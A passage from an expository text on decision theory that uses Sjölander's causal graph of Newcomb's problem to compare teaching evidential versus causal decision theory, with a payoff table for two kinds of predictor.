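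In Sjölander's graph of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from a person's decision theory to the act and to the prediction, and from each of these to the money. Characteristics such as age, sex and education can influence the person's theory, the act and the prediction. No arrow runs from the act to the prediction. Let *Δ* be the amount by which teaching people causal instead of evidential decision theory would raise the probability that the predictor expects two boxes. If evidential agents take one box and causal agents take both, the evidential agents come out ahead on average by

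*Δ* × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

The policymaker should therefore teach evidential decision theory if *Δ* is above 0.001 and causal decision theory if it is below. The answer depends on what the predictor looks at:

| What the predictor uses | *Δ* | Average if everyone is evidential | Average if everyone is causal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eye movements and brain activity that reveal how people decide | 0.8 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
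| Only age, sex and education, which lead it to expect one box from half the population | 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Both predictors could have been right about 90% of people before the policymaker intervened. The second would become less accurate afterwards, because people would change how they decide without changing their age, sex or education. An evidential agent who relied on that predictor's past record would still take one box, and would get $1,000 less than by taking both.

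In Sjölander's model, a causal agent, who chooses the act with the best expected effects, takes both boxes however large *Δ* is. Sjölander favors personal decision theory, which tells agents to maximize what they themselves would get, not what people in their population would get on average. Agents who follow it also take both boxes. He proves that this theory does best if agents' beliefs are accurate and their decision theory affects their results only through their acts. Newcomb's problem violates the second condition when *Δ* is above zero, because an agent's decision theory then also affects the prediction.

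The policymaker also has to act early. A lesson in evidential decision theory at 7:30AM, like the friend's letter at 7:45AM, comes after the prediction, so the pupil will probably find the million only if the predictor could foresee at 7AM that the lesson would be convincing.
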